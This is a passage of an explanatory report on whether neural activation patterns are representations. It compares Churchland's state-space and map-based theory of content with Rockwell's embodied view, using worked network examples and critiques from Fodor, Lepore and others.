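# Are Neural Activation Patterns Representations? The Eliminativist and Joint-Relation Accounts Compared

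## What is an activation pattern, and when is it called a representation?

An activation pattern is the set of activity levels that a group of neurons, or of units in an artificial neural network, has at one moment. Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers write such a pattern as a list of numbers, and they often call it a representation of something, such as a face, a word, or a place in a maze. Calling it a representation implies that the pattern is about that thing, and philosophers who accept the same mathematics disagree over what could make that true.

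The philosopher Paul Churchland holds that mental states are activation patterns in the brain. Teed Rockwell thinks brain activity is only part of what makes up the mind. In *Neither brain nor ghost*, Rockwell (2005) argues that the mind has no neat boundary at the skull, or even at the skin. He describes it as a "behavioral field" that fluctuates within a nexus of brain, body and world. Joshua Stein, who had eliminativist leanings, compared the two philosophers in *The View from Vector Space* (Stein, 2014). He found that both describe the mind in the vocabulary of vector spaces, so some of their disagreement might be a difference of emphasis. Whether it is depends on exactly what each of them claims, and stating those claims requires some technical terms.

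### Units, weights and state spaces

An artificial network consists of units, each holding one number called its activation, which lies between 0 and 1 in the examples here. The nearest counterparts in a brain are a neuron and its firing rate. Each connection from one unit to another has a weight, a positive or negative number that determines how strongly activity in the first unit pushes the second up or down. A unit's input is the sum of its incoming activations, each multiplied by the weight on its connection. Activations change with every new stimulus, while weights change slowly through learning.

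Suppose a layer (a set of units at the same stage of processing) has only two units, the first with an activation of 0.7 and the second with 0.3. The pattern is the vector (0.7, 0.3), which one can plot as a point in a square, 0.7 of the way across and 0.3 of the way up. That square is the layer's state space, which contains every pattern the two units could take and has one dimension for each unit. Three units would need a cube, and a thousand units would need a thousand-dimensional space, which nobody can picture, though the arithmetic stays the same.

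The distance between two points measures how similar the patterns are. The straight-line distance from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.6, 0.4) is about 0.14, and to (0.2, 0.9) about 0.78, so (0.6, 0.4) is more similar to it. But closeness does not guarantee a similar effect on the rest of the network. Suppose the two units feed a third through weights of 2 and −1, and the third unit switches on when its input exceeds 0.5. The pattern (0.7, 0.3) gives an input of 1.4 − 0.3 = 1.1 and (0.6, 0.4) gives 0.8, so both switch the unit on, while (0.2, 0.9) gives −0.5 and leaves it off. The points (0.4, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.4) are also close together, but the first gives 0.6 and switches the unit on, while the second gives 0.4 and leaves it off. In effect, the weights and threshold divide the square along a line, and all the points on one side have the same result downstream. A set of neighbouring points that have the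 same effect on the rest of the network is called a region.

When activity changes over time, the point moves along a path called a trajectory. A face in a photograph might correspond to a point or a small region, while a smile spreading across the face would more naturally correspond to a trajectory.

Churchland's account of the brain, as Stein presents it, starts with populations of sensory neurons, such as the rods and cones of the retina. Each later population along the pathway has its own state space and its own family of categories. Where the regions lie in each space depends on the weights, and therefore on what the brain has learned.

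### Vehicle, content and the possibility of error

A state space by itself represents nothing. An engineer can plot the temperature and pressure of the gas in a cylinder as a point on a plane, trace how the point moves, and mark the region where the safety valve opens. Nobody thinks the state of the gas therefore represents the valve or anything else.

Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle, the physical state that does the representing, from its content, which is what the representation is about or what it presents as being the case. With a road map, the vehicle is inked paper and the content is a layout of roads. If an activation pattern is a representation, the pattern is the vehicle. We still need to explain what its content is and why it has that content, and measuring the pattern more precisely will not explain either.

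The usual test for whether something is a representation is whether it can misrepresent, as a map does when it shows a bridge that no one ever built. *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (2023), a survey of researchers, counts this requirement among the few points on which philosophers of representation agree. Smoke carries information about a fire and tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but neither can misrepresent. If a tree forms no ring in a drought year, the forester who counts the rings makes the mistake about its age.

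The requirement is a problem for the simplest theory of content, on which a pattern represents whatever it reliably correlates with. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, discuss the fusiform face area, a part of the brain that responds to faces, and suppose for the sake of argument that it responds the same way to electrical outlets that look like faces. We want to say that the brain misrepresents the outlet as a face, but the correlation theory doesn't allow this. The activity correlates with faces-or-outlets, so it represents faces-or-outlets and is correct in both cases.

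To count this case as an error, we need some standard besides the correlation. Baker and colleagues describe two that researchers use. One is what the information is useful for. If the task is to identify other people, a response to an outlet fails at the task. The other is the state's actual effect on later processing and behaviour. By this standard, the state misrepresents when it leads the animal to act as if a face were there. Baker and colleagues distinguish three conceptions of representation (as information, as usable information, and as information in use) and don't rank them, because they serve different research projects. The first is common in machine learning, where any activity in a network's hidden layers counts as a representation of the input, and questions of error need not arise.

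Working scientists seem less committed than philosophers to the idea that representations can be wrong. The 2023 survey had 736 participants, including neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers, and a very large majority of each group said that cognition involves representations. Yet when the survey described a neuron or brain area that responded to faces, the scientists on average neither agreed nor disagreed that the response represented the faces. They were more willing to say that the brain responded to the faces or processed them. When an area that responds to faces responded once to a house, neuroscientists and psychologists tended to deny that it had misrepresented anything. *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* interprets these answers as signs of an imprecise concept, perhaps too imprecise to separate representations from natural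 signs such as smoke. A brief description of one unusual response may also have given participants too little information to judge. Still, a statement that some area "represents faces" may assert no more than a correlation.

Churchland and Rockwell need more than that because, according to Stein, both want a theory in which some representations amount to knowledge, which makes sense only if others can be mistaken.

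### The view both accounts reject

Much philosophy of mind since the 1960s has modelled the content of thoughts on the content of sentences. On these views, the content of a representation is its truth conditions, the circumstances in which it would be true. In Stein's example, the content that he is reclining on a brown couch is the same whether someone believes it, wants it to be true, or merely imagines it. Jerry Fodor's language of thought hypothesis, defended in his 1975 book, takes the comparison literally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* explains that, on this view, we think in a mental language, Mentalese, whose words combine into sentences. The meaning of each sentence depends on the meanings of its words and how they combine. To believe that whales are mammals is to stand in the right psychological relation to a Mentalese sentence with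 that meaning. Reasoning is a causal sequence of such sentences, in which "whales are mammals" and "Moby Dick is a whale" lead to "Moby Dick is a mammal".

Fodor's view easily accounts for error, since a sentence can be false. Churchland and Rockwell's main objection, according to Stein, is that it studies content in isolation from the physical structure that realises it. Churchland (1981) had earlier argued, in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, that learning cannot fundamentally consist in storing and manipulating sentence-like states, because a creature has to acquire that skill, and infants and animals learn a great deal before or without language. Fodor could reply, as Churchland acknowledged, that the sentence-like medium is innate. Churchland's alternative does without inner sentences but still allows truth conditions to be ascribed to an activation pattern.

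In that 1981 paper, Churchland argued that common-sense psychology, the everyday practice of explaining what people do by citing their beliefs and desires, is a theory, that it is radically false, and that a completed neuroscience will displace it. His eliminativism rejects the propositional attitudes, states such as believing *that it is raining*, which pair an attitude with something shaped like a sentence. He keeps representation and has a detailed theory of it. Others use "eliminativist" for a more sweeping position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* describes Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who deny that basic cognitive states have any content, and Anthony Chemero, who explains behaviour without inner representations by treating an agent and its environment as a coupled system, each continuously changing the other. The shared label is confusing here because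 these writers draw on embodied cognition, the tradition on Rockwell's side of the comparison rather than Churchland's.

The label "eliminativist" is also odd because identifying mental states with activation patterns implies that mental states exist. Physicists who identified light with electromagnetic radiation still held that light exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats reduction and elimination as competing outcomes for a concept. Churchland can accept both because he applies them to different things. He eliminates sentence-like beliefs but identifies perceptions and other representations with patterns of neural activity. This report calls that combination the eliminativist account, and calls Rockwell's view that a mental state is a relation among brain, body and world the joint-relation account.

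### Three claims about the neural state

Three claims are easy to run together here, and all of them appear in Stein's paper.

(a) Falling in a certain region of a state space is sufficient for a pattern to have a certain content.

(b) A full description of the whole neural state leaves out nothing that makes the mental state what it is.

(c) The mental state includes body and world as well as the neural state.

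The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes claim (b) to straightforward eliminativists, for whom there is "nothing more to the mind than what occurs in the brain". Claim (c) is Rockwell's. Claim (a) is narrower than either. It concerns only content, and usually only one layer or population of neurons, whereas (b) concerns the whole mental state and the whole brain.

Because of that difference in scope, (a) can fail while (b) holds. The two units at (0.7, 0.3) give the downstream unit an input of 1.1, which switches it on. Suppose another unit elsewhere in the network is connected to the same downstream unit with a weight of −1. This added unit has no effect when its activation is 0, but when its activation is 1, the downstream unit receives only 0.1 and stays off. The two-unit layer is at the same point in both cases, yet the results are opposite. If a state's effects help determine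 its content, the layer's position is not sufficient for the content, and (a) is false of that layer. The example is still consistent with (b), because the network as a whole was in two different states, (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0.7, 0.3, 1), and this difference within the network explains the different results.

A defender of (a) can save the claim in this example by enlarging the space to include every unit that matters. But adding units brings (a) closer to a claim about the whole neural state and further from the attractive picture of a single layer with a region for faces.

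A pattern's effect also depends on the weights. If the two weights in the example are swapped, so that the first unit has −1 and the second has 2, the same pattern gives an input of −0.1 and leaves the downstream unit off. Stein quotes Churchland on a small face-recognition network whose background information is stored in its weights, with 327,680 connections into the second layer and the same number into the output layer. So the "whole neural state" in (b) has to include connections as well as current activity, or it would leave out most of what the network has learned. This makes the slogan that a mental state simply is an activation pattern somewhat harder to defend.

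Claims (b) and (c) contradict each other. If body and world are parts of the mental state, a description of the neural state omits them and is not exhaustive. The contradiction depends on taking "includes" literally, since Churchland agrees that the world causes activation patterns, and his ladder begins at the sense organs. Rockwell makes the stronger claim that body and world belong to the mental state itself, much as a marriage includes two people. Nerves in the arm count as body here, although they are neural, because Stein lists the peripheral nervous system among the things that Rockwell adds to the state of the brain.

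Two people's brains could match neuron for neuron even though one has her hand in cold water and the other has no hand, only a device that stimulates the severed nerve. According to (b), they are in the same mental state, but under (c) they need not be, because only the first person's state includes a hand and water.

Claims (a) and (c), however, are compatible. A passport number is enough to identify a traveller, though it leaves out nearly everything about her. Similarly, a region of a state space could be sufficient for the content *cold* even if the state of feeling the cold includes the hand. If an experiment found the same content whenever activity entered a given region, the result would support (a), and both Churchland and Rockwell could accept it.

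## How does Churchland get from a point in the space to a content?

Churchland calls his theory of content state-space semantics. *Neurophilosophy at Work* (Churchland 2007) describes a concept as a point, region or trajectory in a space of neural activity, whereas Fodor treats it as a word-like item in a mental language. On Churchland's view, a brain has the concept of a face if one region of some state space responds to faces and little else. The theory has to explain how learning produces such a region and why its content is faces. Churchland's account of learning has stayed much the same since 1989, but he has revised his account of content, which is also more disputed.

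### How learning divides a space

Churchland pictures perception as a set of ladders. In each one, a population of sensory cells on the bottom rung sends fibres to a second population, which sends fibres to a third, and so on. In a passage from *Plato's Camera* (2012) that Stein quotes, Churchland says that sensory information passes through "a succession of distinct representational formats". The connections between one rung and the next turn one activation vector into another. Two photographs of the same woman, one in sunlight and one in shade, would produce very different patterns in the eye, but the patterns a few rungs higher could lie close together.

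Stein extends the hierarchy to social perception. Activity in a region for faces sets off activity in regions for a particular person, and then for an expression such as distaste. The process can also go wrong. We see faces in Arcimboldo's paintings of heads made from fruit and vegetables because the arrangement produces some of the activity that a face would.

An artificial network typically starts with random weights. Training compares the network's output with the correct output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The earlier unit, with weights of 2 and −1 and a threshold of 0.5, receives an input of only 0.4 from the pattern (0.4, 0.4), so it stays off. If it should switch on, raising the first weight to 2.3 brings its input to 0.52, which is enough. But this also moves the line that divides the square, so it affects other patterns. Training therefore takes many small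 corrections. In *Plato's Camera* Churchland turns to Hebbian learning, a mechanism more plausible for brains, in which a connection strengthens when the neurons at both ends are active together.

Churchland illustrates the result with two categories, F and G. Before training, inputs produce patterns that spread fairly evenly across the second population's space. After training, the patterns for Fs lie in one tight cluster and the patterns for Gs in another, with a nearly empty zone between them. People similarly rate two items from one familiar category as more alike than two items on either side of its boundary, even when both pairs differ physically by the same amount.

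The centre of such a cluster is the prototype. Bickle, Mandik and Landreth (2019), in *The Philosophy of Neuroscience*, also allow the prototype to be a small volume around the centre. Suppose a layer of two units has learned a prototype A at (0.9, 0.2) and a prototype B at (0.1, 0.8), and a new input produces the pattern (0.7, 0.3). The pattern's distance is √(0.2² + 0.1²), or about 0.22, from A and √(0.6² + 0.5²), or about 0.78, from B. It is nearer to A, so it counts as an A. The pattern (0.52, 0.5) would also count as an A, but only just, since it is about 0.48 from A and 0.52 from B.

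The network can sort patterns by their nearest prototype without measuring these distances. The points nearer to A than to B are exactly those for which 0.8 times the first activation minus 0.6 times the second is more than 0.1. A downstream unit with weights 0.8 and −0.6 and a threshold of 0.1 therefore sorts the patterns the same way, and "nearest to prototype A" is our description of what its weights achieve.

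The network never has to produce the prototype pattern itself. Churchland notes that a network could never encounter a perfectly typical instance of anything. A pattern's content depends on the region it falls in, and the prototype marks where that region is. He thinks this answers Plato's question of how we can have ideas of perfect things when we have seen only imperfect ones. A broad sample of imperfect examples is enough to fix a region and therefore its centre.

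Churchland insists that brains acquire these regions by learning. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections, and he calculates that the genome is at least five orders of magnitude too small to specify their weights. A review of *Plato's Camera* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that nobody thinks genes specify the weight of each connection. Nativists think that genes, development and environment together produce some mental structure without learning. The review cites monkeys that could tell faces apart almost normally even though they had never seen one, because the people who raised them wore masks. This counts against learning as the only source of a face space. It does less damage to state-space semantics, because a region that developed without learning could still have the same position among other regions.

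### Two early networks

Churchland drew much of his evidence from small artificial networks of the late 1980s and early 1990s. These networks are now outdated, but he based his theory on them and was still using them in 2012.

In 1989, Churchland used the example of a network that distinguished undersea mines from rocks by their sonar echoes. Fujiwara (藤原, 2022), in *チャーチランドの神経計算論的理論観*, a Japanese study of Churchland's view of scientific theories, writes that after training, the state space of the network's hidden layer (the layer between input and output) had one region for mines and one for rocks. Each contained a smaller region of typical cases. Churchland went on to treat explanation in general as the activation of a prototype. Someone who sees a cord sticking out of a bush and realises that it is a rat's tail has activated the prototype *rat*, and thereby understands what the cord is.

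Garrison Cottrell's face network, published in 1991, had 64 × 64 = 4,096 input units, one for each dot in a photograph, and a middle layer of only 80 units. If every input unit connects to every middle unit, there are 4,096 × 80 = 327,680 connections, which matches Churchland's count. He counts the same number of connections into the output layer, so that layer must also have had 4,096 units, enough to reproduce the whole picture. This fits the account of the training in Isaac's (2014) *Review of Paul M. Churchland, Plato's Camera*. The network had to reproduce photographs of faces at its output after compressing each one into 80 numbers, and it could do so only by exploiting regularities in how faces vary.

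Nobody gave the network the labels "male" and "female" during this training. Yet Isaac reports that the middle layer had separate regions for male and female faces, and that pictures of the same person fell close together. Churchland often describes the network differently, as one trained to tell faces from other things, men from women and one person from another. The descriptions are compatible if a further layer learned to identify those categories from the activity of the 80 middle units. The difference matters for a theory of content because it is natural to think that labels supplied by a trainer give the regions their content, but regions that form without labels must get it from something else.

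In one test, the researchers covered 20 per cent of a photograph of a woman called Mary with a grey band across her eyes. Churchland reports that the network still identified her. When the researchers converted the middle layer's pattern back into a picture, it included eyes that were approximately Mary's. Similar faces had neighbouring patterns, and the patterns for masculine-looking women and feminine-looking men lay near the boundary between the sexes.

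Each middle unit responded most strongly to a blurred, vaguely face-like pattern covering the whole grid, rather than to a nose, an eye or any other feature with an everyday name. Churchland concludes that a network can have the concept *face* without the concepts *nose* and *eye*, from which Locke or Hume would have built it. He adds that children also learn to tell faces apart well before they can tell noses or eyes apart.

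Later research on primate brains supports Churchland's view that brains code a face by its position in a space. According to Medical Xpress (2017), Le Chang and Doris Tsao found that each face cell, a neuron that responds to faces, codes an axis of a many-dimensional "face space", not one particular face as some experts had believed. A limited number of cells can therefore distinguish billions of faces. Caltech Magazine's *Object Lesson* reports that Tsao's laboratory has since found that the brain areas for faces belong to a larger, orderly map of objects. These findings don't explain why a position has the content it has.

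### Background knowledge in the weights

Fodor had raised a problem for the classical theory that thinking is computation over sentences. The best interpretation of a scene may depend on everything one believes. For example, judging whether a half-hidden face in a crowd is Mary's may require considering the light, her new haircut and whether she is in the country. A mind that stored its beliefs as sentences would apparently have to search all of them, which it would never have time to do.

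In a passage Stein quotes, Churchland answers that a network with its background information in its weights doesn't have to search that information, because every input passes through the weights. Cottrell's network applied all the connections into its middle layer to each photograph, so whatever it had learned about faces affected each result at once. Churchland estimates that the brain can perform some 100 trillion elementary operations simultaneously, at least ten times a second.

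This works for knowledge that training has built into the connections between the picture and the answer. It is less clear how it covers the fact that Mary left the country yesterday, which someone hears only once and has nothing to do with how she looks. Chater (2000), in *Contrary Views*, argued that the cognitive and neural sciences had made no progress in explaining thinking that draws on open-ended everyday knowledge, and that the networks of the time were far too limited to help. That assessment of networks is out of date, because large language models store a huge amount of everyday knowledge in their weights and can use it without searching a list of sentences. Churchland's answer therefore describes something a machine can do, though it doesn't follow that people do it the same way.

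Storing knowledge in the weights makes it hard to explain how people share concepts, because no two people have the same weights. McCauley (1993), in *Brainwork*, finds a tension in Churchland's view. Churchland wrote that we need the weights to explain how concepts change, since two systems whose spaces have nearly the same regions can still respond differently to new experience. But he also wrote that people react to the world in similar ways because their spaces divide similarly, not because their connections match. So if people share concepts, we should look to the layout of the regions for what they have in common.

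### From separate regions to a map

One can find a network's prototypes without knowing what any of them represents. Churchland points out that one only needs to feed in a large random sample of inputs and observe where the patterns cluster. The point (0.9, 0.2) does not itself show whether prototype A represents mines, faces or the letter Q.

The obvious way to add content is to label each region by its usual cause, so that region A represents mines because mines produce activity there. Fodor's and Fred Dretske's theories of content refine this idea. In both, each basic representation gets its content from its own causal connection with something in the world, independently of the others.

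In *Plato's Camera*, Churchland instead proposes domain-portrayal semantics. On this view, a whole state space represents a domain, such as human faces or musical instruments, in the way a map represents an area, and a region has content only through its place in that space. Fujiwara illustrates this with a street map. A mark on the map represents a certain church because its distances from the other marks match the church's distances from the surrounding buildings and roads. If the mark were cut out of the map, it would represent nothing. Similarly, a region represents Mary's face because it lies near the regions for faces like hers and far from the regions for faces unlike hers. The pattern of distances in the space matches the pattern of similarities among the faces.

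A pattern of activity therefore doesn't have to look like Mary. Churchland adopts the psychologist Roger Shepard's 1968 suggestion that representation depends on a correspondence between two sets of relations rather than on a resemblance between a thing and its image.

Churchland uses the example of satellite navigation in a rental car, which combines a stored street map with a signal of the car's current position, because a driver needs both. The learned layout of the space is like the map and lasts for years, while the activation pattern at a given moment is like the car's position. When someone sees Mary, the pattern falls in Mary's region of the space.

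The comparison with a map allows for two kinds of error. The map itself may be inaccurate, like an astronomical framework that puts the earth at the centre of the heavens. Or the map may be good but the position on it wrong. For example, the correlation theory couldn't count it as a mistake when a brain area responds to electrical outlets as if they were faces. But if the region gets its content from its place among other regions for faces, activity produced by an outlet is in the wrong place on the map.

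A theory of content should also say when two people have the same concept. Churchland answers by comparing shapes. He imagines two networks that classify faces into four families, so that the prototypes form the corners of a solid figure in each space. If one can rotate the figures until they coincide, the corners that meet have the same content, and nobody needs to know what causes activity at any of them. Real spaces rarely match exactly, so he also defines a degree of similarity. For each pair of corresponding distances, L1 in one space and L2 in the other:

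Sim = 1 − average of |L1 − L2| / (L1 + L2)

Suppose the distances between three prototypes are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 in one network and 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6 in the other. The fractions are then 0, 0 and about 0.09, and the similarity is 0.97. The number of units in each network doesn't affect the result, because three points form a triangle in 80 dimensions just as they do in two. But if every distance in one network were double the corresponding distance in the other, the formula would give only 0.67 for two triangles of the same shape, so one would have to rescale them first. Researchers still develop comparisons of this kind. Townsend (2023), for example, extended a method that Laakso and Cottrell published in 2000 to a broad range of newer networks.

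The main argument for preferring maps to causal labels begins with Churchland's observation that no law of nature connects things like socks, as such, with any state of the brain. Socks vary a great deal and resemble slippers, mittens and hand-puppets, so a child can respond to them reliably only after learning how they differ from these. The causal connection that is supposed to give *sock* its content would then depend on the same knowledge that Fodor says content doesn't require.

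The Notre Dame review replies that Fodor never needed such a law. He can allow other representations to help connect socks with the mental symbol for socks, as long as their contents aren't part of that symbol's content. So both sides can accept that recognising a sock takes knowledge. They disagree over whether that knowledge is part of the concept's meaning, and facts about how children learn to recognise socks don't settle this. The review adds that a causal theorist could adopt Churchland's state spaces as an account of the vehicles and explain their content another way.

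Isaac doubts that similarity of shape is enough for representation. Some hexagons represent France, but most don't, even though they have a similar shape. A triangle of prototypes might match three faces, three wines and three towns equally well. A larger set of prototypes would have fewer accidental matches, but resemblance alone still wouldn't determine which of the matching sets it represents. Recent definitions of map-like representation often add a further condition. Artiga (2026) defines a structural representation as a mechanism that uses a correspondence between vehicles and a domain to accomplish a task, but finds it unclear whether the concept can fill the role philosophers give it.

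Fujiwara argues that two people's maps can have the same shape even when the people understand different things. Two visitors to an aquarium see a horseshoe crab swimming on its back, and both recognise it. Their state spaces for aquatic animals have the same shape, but one visitor's space includes a dimension for how animals swim and the other's doesn't. Only the first visitor can explain the behaviour by saying that horseshoe crabs swim that way. According to the map theory, the visitors still have the same concept of a horseshoe crab and the same theory of aquatic animals. Fujiwara accepts that Churchland's model might work for perception but denies that it accounts for scientific explanation.

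Memories of particular events raise another problem, because they don't belong to any single map. The Notre Dame review suggests that to remember three red tomatoes smashing on the kitchen floor, a brain has to link a region for red in one space with regions for tomatoes, the number three and the kitchen in others. The resulting structure has separate parts that can recur in other memories, which is what Fodor means by a sentence in the language of thought. Churchland might accept the links but refuse to call the result a sentence. Even so, if memories of events need recombinable parts, a theory that describes only the layout of each space leaves out part of their content.

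### What Churchland eliminates and what he keeps

Churchland wants to eliminate beliefs, desires and other sentence-like attitudes. In McCauley's summary, he complains that the common-sense psychology that relies on them offers little insight into sleep, memory or mental illness, has hardly progressed, and has few connections with the other sciences of behaviour. He also rejects the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, because it assumes that knowledge consists of sentence-like states. But he keeps knowledge itself, which he locates in the weights, and concepts, which he locates in regions of the space. He also keeps judgments about good and bad reasoning, although he expects people to express them in a new vocabulary.

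Churchland keeps sensory experience too, and here he is closer to a traditional identity theorist than to an eliminativist. As McCauley explains, Churchland identifies what it is like to see red with a pattern of neural activity at a particular location in the brain's colour space. In support, Churchland points out that when two colours look more like each other than like a third, their patterns are closer together in that space.

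The claim that mental states are activation patterns is most plausible for particular occurrences. When someone recognises Mary this morning, the recognition could be a pattern of activity in that person's brain. But a second person who recognises her has a different pattern, in different neurons, so the pattern can't be what the two have in common. Churchland says explicitly that a shared conceptual framework is abstract. Individuals with different numbers of neurons could share one, and so could systems that aren't brains. Fujiwara therefore thinks it more accurate to say that a state space embodies a framework than that it is identical with one.

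Chater objects that Churchland's argument would eliminate far more than beliefs. Everyday ideas about chairs and money are as loosely organised as everyday ideas about belief, so if this is a reason to deny that beliefs exist, it should also be a reason to deny that chairs do. Churchland exempts chairs because people manufacture them to meet a specification, so whether our concept fits them isn't in question. Chater replies that nobody designed money or democracy that way, and that even chair makers can't decide what counts as a chair. He is willing to accept the eliminativist conclusion for common-sense categories in general, which suggests that the argument gives no special reason to abandon beliefs.

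### Accurate maps or useful ones?

Critics have found it hard to tell how seriously Churchland takes content. Chater thinks eliminativism implies that words and sentences probably have no meanings, yet Churchland talks freely of a semantics for activation patterns. Chater saw "not even the ghost of a theory of meaning" for these patterns. He was reviewing essays from 1987 to 1997, and the map theory is more detailed than anything in them, though the problem of the hexagons suggests that it is incomplete.

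Churchland's treatment of truth shows a similar tension. McCauley notes that Churchland kept using the concept of truth while suggesting that cognition may have a different primary aim, the "ever more finely tuned administration of the organism's behavior". Isaac finds the same two tendencies in *Plato's Camera*. Churchland writes there that the brain's maps capture the objective and timeless structure of the world, but he also recommends judging theories by their consistency and overall success, and he denies a sharp distinction between factual knowledge and practical skill. Isaac thinks the arguments from neural networks fit the practical view better.

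The street map suggests a way to reconcile some of these statements. A map can be more or less accurate about the distances between real places, even though it isn't true or false as a sentence is. So Churchland can deny, as he does, that reference and truth have the central role Fodor gives them, and still be a realist about how well a brain's maps fit the world. But a map can be accurate or inaccurate only if there is a fact about which places it represents. If the map's shape doesn't determine this, and Churchland appeals instead to the map's success in guiding behaviour, then its content depends partly on what the animal does in its surroundings.

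## Is a region of the state space sufficient for a content?

If position in a learned state space is sufficient for content, two networks whose spaces have the same layout must represent the same things, whatever lies outside the networks. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore denied this in a dispute with Churchland through the 1990s. Churchland's main evidence against them was an experiment in which small networks learned to classify colours and arrived at similar layouts. Researchers have since found similarities between much larger networks, but philosophers still disagree over whether networks with similar layouts represent similar things.

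### What gives the dimensions their meaning?

In *The Engine of Reason, the Seat of the Soul* (1995), Churchland drew a face space with three dimensions, each standing for a feature such as nose width. He thought a real face space probably has at least twenty dimensions. A face's position along the nose-width dimension represents how wide its nose is, and faces that look alike lie close together.

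As Fodor and Lepore (1999) point out in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, this works only for some choices of dimension. If we replace the width of the nose with the weight of the face's owner, neighbours in the space no longer look alike. We therefore need to explain what makes one choice right. We could locate apples in a space of colours, because typical apples are red, but we could also locate red in a space of fruits, because typical red is the colour of apples. Adding dimensions doesn't help. The space describes how concepts relate to its dimensions but not how the dimensions relate to one another, so each new dimension leaves more unexplained. If every concept had its own dimension, the space would explain nothing about how concepts relate to one another.

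The dimensions also need meanings of their own. Suppose the concept *dog* gets its content from its position on dimensions for size, furriness and so on. The size dimension can't get its meaning from the position of *dog*, because that would be circular. It might get its meaning from its position in some further space, but then we would have to ask the same question about that space's dimensions. Fodor and Lepore think Churchland stops this regress by appealing to causes, so that a dimension represents redness because red things cause activity along it. They don't object to this, but they ask why the same explanation shouldn't work for dogs. If dogs cause activity in a certain region, perhaps that alone gives the region its content, and its position doesn't matter.

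Churchland could reply that only simple sensory qualities get their content directly from causes, and that all other concepts get theirs from their positions among these qualities. This is a form of concept empiricism, Hume's view that concepts derive from the senses. Fodor and Lepore consider it deeply implausible and suspect that Churchland tacitly assumes it. *Empiricism and State Space Semantics* (2012) argues that empiricism is more workable than it appears and might protect Churchland's theory from their objections, though it raises further concerns about the theory. But even if empiricism is right, a region's content depends on what the senses respond to as well as on the layout of the space.

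Fodor and Lepore's remaining objection concerns comparing concepts between people. Suppose one person thinks that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and another has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person's space has a dimension that the second person's lacks. The theory as Churchland first stated it provides no way to measure how similar their concepts of Nebraska are, because it compares positions only within a single space. People who share all their dimensions may still weight them differently. One may think that philosophers need to be well read and engineers don't, while another thinks the reverse. Fodor and Lepore see this as a restatement of an old problem. If the content of a concept depends on the beliefs that surround it, it's hard to explain how people with different beliefs can share any concepts.

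In all these examples the dimensions are properties, such as the width of a nose, whereas the dimensions of an activation space are neurons or units. Fodor and Lepore accuse Churchland of confusing the two kinds of space. The axes of his face space are named after features, while the axes in his diagram of a network that converts written letters into speech sounds are named after neurons. The two kinds of space would coincide if each unit represented one property, but in Cottrell's face network each middle unit responded to a blurred pattern covering a whole face. We can measure distances in a space of units exactly and still not know which properties, if any, those distances reflect.

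### The same numbers from a fruit scanner

An invented example shows how the layout of a space can fail to determine what the space is about. In it, the network that distinguishes mines from rocks by their sonar echoes has only two hidden units. Mines produce patterns around a prototype at (0.9, 0.2), and rocks around one at (0.1, 0.8). A downstream unit with weights of 0.8 and −0.6 sounds an alarm when its input exceeds 0.1. An echo from one mine produces the pattern (0.7, 0.3), which gives the downstream unit an input of 0.56 − 0.18 = 0.38, so the alarm sounds.

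Someone then replaces the sonar with a scanner that measures the light reflected from peaches, again as a list of numbers between 0 and 1. By luck or design, ripe peaches produce the same lists that mines did, and unripe peaches produce the same lists that rocks did. A ripe peach produces the pattern (0.7, 0.3), and the downstream unit receives 0.38 and switches on, which now opens a gate to the crate for ripe fruit. The weights, the prototypes, the distances and the boundary between the regions have not changed.

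It seems more natural to say that the region now represents ripe peaches, in which case the same position has had two different contents. If position were sufficient for content, the pattern would still represent a mine, and the network would misrepresent every ripe peach it sorted correctly.

A defender of claim (a) could accept that the network is mistaken. It learned its categories from mines and rocks, and people also sometimes misapply familiar categories. But then the region represents mines because of the network's history, which isn't part of the layout. Suppose a second network learned from peaches and happened to end up with the same weights. By the same reasoning, its region would represent ripe peaches, so the two networks would have different contents even though their spaces were identical.

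Another defence is to give both networks a thinner content they can share, such as *the first kind of thing rather than the second*. This makes it hard to explain error. If belonging to the first kind just means producing a pattern in the first region, the network can't be wrong about which things belong to that kind.

Churchland's map theory suggests a better reply. Perhaps two regions are too few to make a map of anything, while a space with thousands of regions would have few accidental matches. Ordinary fruit doesn't vary in the complicated ways that human faces do, and no ordinary scanner would make it seem to. This is a good reason to treat a rich layout as evidence of what a network represents. But if a layout is sufficient for a content, it must be so in every possible case, including unlikely ones. An engineer could pair each of several thousand musical chords with a photograph of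 a face, and build a device that fed the network the photograph's numbers whenever someone played the chord.

*Conceptual Similarity across Sensory and Neural Diversity* (Churchland, 1998) proposes a theory that can deal with these cases. According to the statement of it quoted in Shea's *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (2003), a point's content depends partly on its position "relative to all of the other contentful points" and partly on its causal relations to stable features of the environment. The causal relations explain why the network's map is first a map of the seabed and later a map of fruit. But if content requires them, Churchland has given up the claim that position is sufficient. He doesn't seem to have applied the causal requirement consistently, since his later method of rotating two figures until they coincide makes no use of causes.

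### Do different networks arrive at similar spaces?

Churchland wrote the 1998 paper in response to an experiment by Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell, who had built the face network. In *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998), Laakso and Cottrell wanted to answer Fodor and Lepore's question about how to compare spaces with different dimensions. They proposed to ignore the dimensions and compare only the distances between points.

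To compare two trained networks, they show both networks the same samples and record the hidden-layer pattern that each sample produces. For each network, they then list the straight-line distances between every pair of patterns. With 627 samples, each list has 627 × 626 / 2 = 196,251 distances. The similarity of the two networks is the correlation between their lists. It is high if pairs of samples that are far apart in one network tend to be far apart in the other.

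The networks can have different numbers of units, and rotating, reflecting or enlarging a whole space doesn't change the correlation. If three samples are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 apart in one network and 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 apart in another, the correlation is 1, whereas Churchland's formula gave 0.67 when every distance doubled. But a correlation of 1 doesn't guarantee that the shapes match. The distances 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 also correlate perfectly with 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, although the first three form a nearly equilateral triangle and the last three form a right-angled one.

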